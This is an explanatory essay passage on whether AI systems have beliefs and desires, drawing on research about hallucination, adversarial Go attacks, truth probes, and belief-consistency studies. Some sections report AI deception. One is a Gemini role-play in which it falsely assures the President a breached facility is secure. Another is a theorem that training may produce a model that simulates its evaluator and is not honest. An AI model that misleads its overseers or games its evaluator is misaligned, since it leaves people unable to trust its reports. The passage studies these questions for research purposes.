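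Suppose the statements are about the birthdays of 100 people, and every year has 365 days. There are 100 true statements of the form "Ann's birthday is 3 May" and 36,400 false ones. All the true statements are equally common in the training distribution, but the model's training sample happens to mention only 80 of the people. The model gives each of those 80 birthdays a probability of 0.01. For each of the other 20 people, it spreads a probability of 0.01 evenly over the 365 dates.

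Each of those dates has a probability of 1/36,500, just below the threshold of 1/36,400. The model therefore rejects the 20 true birthdays missing from its training data and accepts no errors, so err_IIV is 0.1. The accepted statements have a total probability of 0.8 in both the model and the training distribution, so δ is 0. The bound is 0.2 − 100/36,400, or about 19.7%. The model's actual error rate is 0.2 × 364/365, or about 19.9%.

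In practice, nobody can count the facts missing from a sample of text, but if many birthdays appear in it exactly once, many others are probably missing. Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, we should expect a pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proved an earlier version of this for facts that follow no pattern.

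The bound holds for any model trained on only valid text, but it is informative only if errors greatly outnumber valid statements and δ is small. A model could avoid every falsehood in the example by generating "I don't know" in place of the 20 missing birthdays. If that answer never appears in the training text, δ rises to 0.2 and the bound drops below zero. Falsehoods are therefore not inevitable, but this model avoids them only by doing worse at its training objective, which is to predict the text.

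Later training could reward such a model for admitting ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday then has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" has no chance. Vempala, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the same work, proposes deducting points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer lost three points, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above 75%.

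A process can have an error rate of zero in the limit and still err infinitely often. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies algorithms that must generate correct strings of an unknown language. It proves that for some collections of languages, an algorithm can bring its error rate down to zero in the limit, but no algorithm can make only finitely many errors. For example, if a process erred only on its 1st, 2nd, 4th, 8th and 16th outputs, and so on, it would never stop making errors, but their share of its output would approach zero.

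### A superhuman player that loses to weak ones

A system's record can also lack errors because nobody has tested it under the conditions that produce them. KataGo, the strongest program with public code for the board game Go, learned by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that programs trained to beat KataGo did so, even though they lost to human amateurs.

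KataGo's developer then trained it to resist such attacks. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions and one they had put through nine rounds of attack and defence themselves. More search makes KataGo stronger, and 64 search steps per move are enough for superhuman play.

| Version of KataGo | Search steps per move | Win rate of one attacker |
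|---|---|---|
| 2022, before any defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

The defences worked against attackers KataGo had already met. After the nine rounds, for instance, it lost only a few per cent of its games against the earlier attackers. New attackers still won, and they made KataGo commit blunders that humans easily avoid. The final attacker from the nine rounds won 90% of its games, though only 42% when KataGo used 65,536 search steps per move. A human expert could reproduce some of the wins. Tseng and colleagues also built a professional-level program with a different type of network, which was also vulnerable. They suspect that self-play causes the vulnerability, because an opponent with the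 same blind spots never exposes them.

Before 2022, someone who knew only KataGo's results against ordinary opponents could reasonably have called its play close to flawless. Those results showed that it was reliable in familiar conditions, but they gave no sign of the weakness discovered that year. By contrast, the proof for a verified endgame table covers even positions that no opponent has ever reached.

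The losses also bear on what KataGo's internal states represent. Suppose it chooses a losing move because its network rates the resulting position as won. The rating is false if it means the position is won, but it may be true if it means only that the position resembles those KataGo won against itself. The first reading is better if training gives the rating its function, because training kept ratings that helped KataGo win. The rating then misrepresents the position, though it is not necessarily a false belief.

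### Whether prediction calls for beliefs

Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann argue in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) that keeping track of the truth may help a language model predict words. They are replying to critics who say that these models have no use for truth because they only learn to predict words. Evolution selects animals for survival and reproduction, whatever they believe, yet it produced animals with beliefs, presumably because being right about things like where to find water helps them survive. Similarly, most texts that contain "347 × 29 =" continue with the correct product, 10,063. A model can't have memorised every such product, so it will predict better if it can work them out.

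This shows only that models might have beliefs. Keeping track of what people *say* also helps a model predict text. To continue an astrologer's column, a model needs information about what astrologers claim, but it doesn't need to take those claims to be true. So even if part of a model tracks the truth, the truth may be just one of many things the model tracks. We would need a further reason to call that part the model's own view.

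In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that an internal state should meet if it is to count as something like a belief:

- Accuracy: it matches the truth on subjects where we would expect the model to be right.
- Coherence: it respects logic, so that the model doesn't mark both a sentence and its negation as true.
- Uniformity: the same kind of state does this job across different subjects, such as geography and medicine.
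- Use: the model's output depends on the state, so that changing the state changes the output in a suitable way.

Researchers look for belief-like states with probes, which are small programs that learn to classify sentences as true or false from a network's internal activity. Levinstein and Herrmann tested two kinds of probe in 2023 and found that they generalised badly. A probe that did well on plain statements could fail on the negations of similar statements. This might mean that the network has no coherent belief-like state, or only that the probes had learned to detect something else that usually goes with truth.

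None of the four conditions (accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use) requires the model to have made a mistake. A model that was always right would be accurate, and its marks would be coherent because truths never contradict each other. Uniformity concerns how the model stores its marks, which doesn't depend on whether any of them are false. But to test for use, an experimenter usually has to change a correct mark into an incorrect one and see what happens. This test requires a model that can hold a false mark when someone interferes with it, so nobody could run it on a mind that was infallible by nature.

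Errors would still help an experimenter work out what a probe has found in a model. It may be the model's representation of "true" or its representation of "most people would say so". If the model and most people were right about everything, the two representations would always match. The experimenter could tell them apart with a question that the model gets wrong and most people get right.

### One number behind sixteen answers

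Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, leave the inside of the model alone and ask whether attributing beliefs to it helps to predict what it does. They gave nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, 500 cases in each of three areas:

- deciding whether patients should have a test for chronic kidney disease
- working out who is the werewolf in transcripts of Werewolf, a game of hidden roles
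- predicting which of two conditions in a social science experiment would have the higher average result.

Each model answered sixteen prompts separately for every case. Three required a probability estimate, such as how likely a patient was to have kidney disease, and the other thirteen required a decision. One decision prompt was an instruction to recommend a test if the probability of disease was at least 20%. Another offered a bet that gained four points if the patient had the disease and lost one point if not. In a third, missing a case was four times as bad as testing a healthy patient. An agent that maximises expected value should treat these three decision prompts alike, since each calls for "yes" when the probability is above 1/(4 + 1), or 20%.

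Smolin and Wilder assume that a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lies behind all sixteen answers. For each decision j, they fit the equation

log-odds of "yes" = α_j + β_j × log-odds of z,

with β_j above zero, so that a higher z always makes "yes" more likely. The numbers α_j and β_j together fix the level of belief at which the model switches from "no" to "yes". In new cases, they inferred z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others.

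The predictions worked well for the most capable models. Given two cases in which a model gave different answers, they put the cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They also accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. For the best models, the probability a model stated when asked had over 90% as much predictive power as all its other answers combined. The predictions worked less well for weaker models, many of which needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision described in other terms.

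This is good evidence that the stronger models are coherent, which others had doubted, but weaker evidence that they have beliefs. A risk calculator that turned a patient's age and medical history into a probability and compared it with whatever threshold the user chose would pass the kidney test perfectly, yet few people would say that it believed anything about the patient. Unlike the calculator, the models also pass similar tests on werewolves and social science, including when Smolin and Wilder fitted the equation to two of the areas and tested it on the third. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

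The method infers z from the model's answers, not from the facts, so it doesn't depend on whether the model errs. A model could be wrong about every patient and still pass. But it does depend on uncertainty. A model that was always certain and correct about who had the disease would have a z of 0 or 1 in every case, and would give the same decision for each patient whether the threshold was 5% or 33%. Its answers would be perfectly predictable, but they wouldn't show where it switched from "no" to "yes".

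Asking for a probability also helps with the problem of Ann and Beth, the stallholders who make the same choices although their beliefs and desires differ. A model's decisions alone can't show whether it assigns the disease a high probability or just puts a high weight on not missing it. Smolin and Wilder use the stated probability to fix the scale of z. This requires the extra assumption that it is a sincere, if imprecise, report, but a model might state different probabilities in different contexts.

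### Views that change with the role

Some of this variation occurs even when the case stays the same. Smolin and Wilder had two of the models reason about a case five times and state a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before them. This suggests that some views belong to a particular conversation and not to the model in general. It doesn't by itself count against the models having beliefs, since people also reach different conclusions on different days.

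Role-play is a more serious difficulty. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a test in which a model plays a secret service agent who has to tell the President whether a facility is secure, when it has in fact been breached. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, and described itself snapping to attention. The stage directions suggest that the model was writing fiction. If so, the assurance is not evidence of what the model believes, even though on its own it looks like a lie or a false belief.

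Smith and colleagues compare this with a prompt telling Gemini that it is Qwen, a model from another company. In the role-play scenarios, Gemini almost always identified itself correctly when asked to stop and describe itself. After the Qwen prompt, it was very difficult to get Gemini to do so. The effect was much weaker when the prompt told it to *pretend* to be Qwen. They conclude that the first wording seems to have changed what Gemini actually believed about its identity. If Gemini had just been following instructions persistently, they think, it would have kept up the pretence as well.

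This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because training might have taught Gemini to keep one kind of role and drop another. Even if the prompt did change a belief, that is no reason to deny that Gemini has beliefs, since beliefs should change with evidence. A patient who wakes up with no memory will believe the doctor who tells her what her name is, and a model may have little other evidence of its own name. A change that came only from a new role, while the evidence stayed the same, would count against belief. To recognise such a change, we have to know which statements belong to the role, and Smith and colleagues think researchers don't yet have reliable ways of telling.

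### Answers that nobody can check

It would help if developers could train a model to report its beliefs honestly. They can easily reward honesty when they can check the answer, but they also want honest answers about things they can't check. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on such training.

In one example, a model learns to say whether pieces of code are correct, and an engineer scores its answers. Every piece in the training set is simple enough for her to judge, so her scores are never wrong. A model that reports whether the code is correct would do perfectly in this training, and so would a model that reports what the engineer would say. Their answers would differ only when the code contains a bug too subtle for her to notice.

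The theorem generalises this. Suppose the reward depends on an evaluator's best guess, and the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method does not favour any of the models that do perfectly in training over the others, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the model can learn to predict, every model that is optimal by the evaluator's scores, in all conditions, simulates the evaluator.

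Friedl and colleagues assume that the model has beliefs, so their theorem can't be evidence that it does. They represent those beliefs as a causal model of the world that uses the same variables as the developers' own, and they define an honest answer as the one that is most probable under those beliefs. The first result depends mostly on the assumption of indifference. Real training might favour the honest model, for instance if honesty were simpler to learn, and the theorem doesn't give the probability of either outcome. It also doesn't rule out methods that examine a model's internal states as well as its answers.

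One proved result about very capable agents is more hopeful. If an agent has enough information to settle a question and is capable enough, its best guess will always be correct, so its answers will be honest exactly when they are true. Developers could then check its honesty by checking whether its answers are true, but only on questions they can settle themselves. On other questions, even a model that had never given a wrong answer might be reporting its own view or predicting someone else's.

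### Goals written in a file

Identifying desires looks easier in *language agents*, programs that combine a language model with text files of memories, goals and plans. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that some of them already have beliefs and desires. Their main examples are agents in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent records what it observes as sentences in its memory file, and the language model uses the important ones to plan the next day. One agent started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It went round the town inviting the other residents and asking what activities they would like.

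Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply the main theories of belief. The agent acts in ways that would tend to bring about a good party if its memories were true, which is roughly what dispositional accounts require. Interpretationists can point out that the day's conversations make little sense unless the agent wants to hold a party. Those who require inner representations can find them in the file, where sentences with definite meanings affect what the agent does, with English as its language of thought.

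Two theories might imply that these agents lack beliefs or desires. The first says that desiring something involves being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to happen, and the second says that beliefs and desires must work as they do in human psychology. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer the first by arguing that someone could act from duty without any pleasure and still have a desire.

The file separates beliefs from desires more clearly than anything in a chess program. A programmer could replace the goal of holding a party with the goal of preventing one without changing any memories. The agent could then use the same information about who lives where to discourage people from attending. The programmer could also change a memory without changing the goal.

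The goal is written as a statement, "You desire that there be a party", which looks more like a belief about a desire. It works as a desire because the program gives it to the language model as something to plan for. If it appeared in the file as a remark about a neighbour, the agent might not plan anything.

Rehak's objection to intentions in AI systems applies here. He argues that an agent must have intentions of its own, whereas people set the goals of AI systems from outside. An outside source can't be enough to disqualify a goal, since people get many of their desires from their parents or from evolution. A stronger version of the objection is that the language model may be continuing a story about a character who wants a party, much as Gemini played the secret service agent. If so, the desire belongs to the character, and the file doesn't show what the model itself wants, if it wants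 anything. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could reply that they attribute the desire to the whole agent, including its files, and not to the language model inside it. That seems fair, because it is the whole agent that goes round the town inviting people.

Training can leave a system's desires uncertain. Friedl and colleagues prove that if two goals recommend the same actions in all the training conditions, a training method that doesn't favor one perfect performer over another may produce a system that pursues either goal. Suppose engineers train a delivery robot in buildings where the parcel desk always stands beside a red door. The robot never fails to deliver a parcel, but it may be heading for the desk or for the door. To find out which, the engineers could move the desk away from the door and see where the robot goes.
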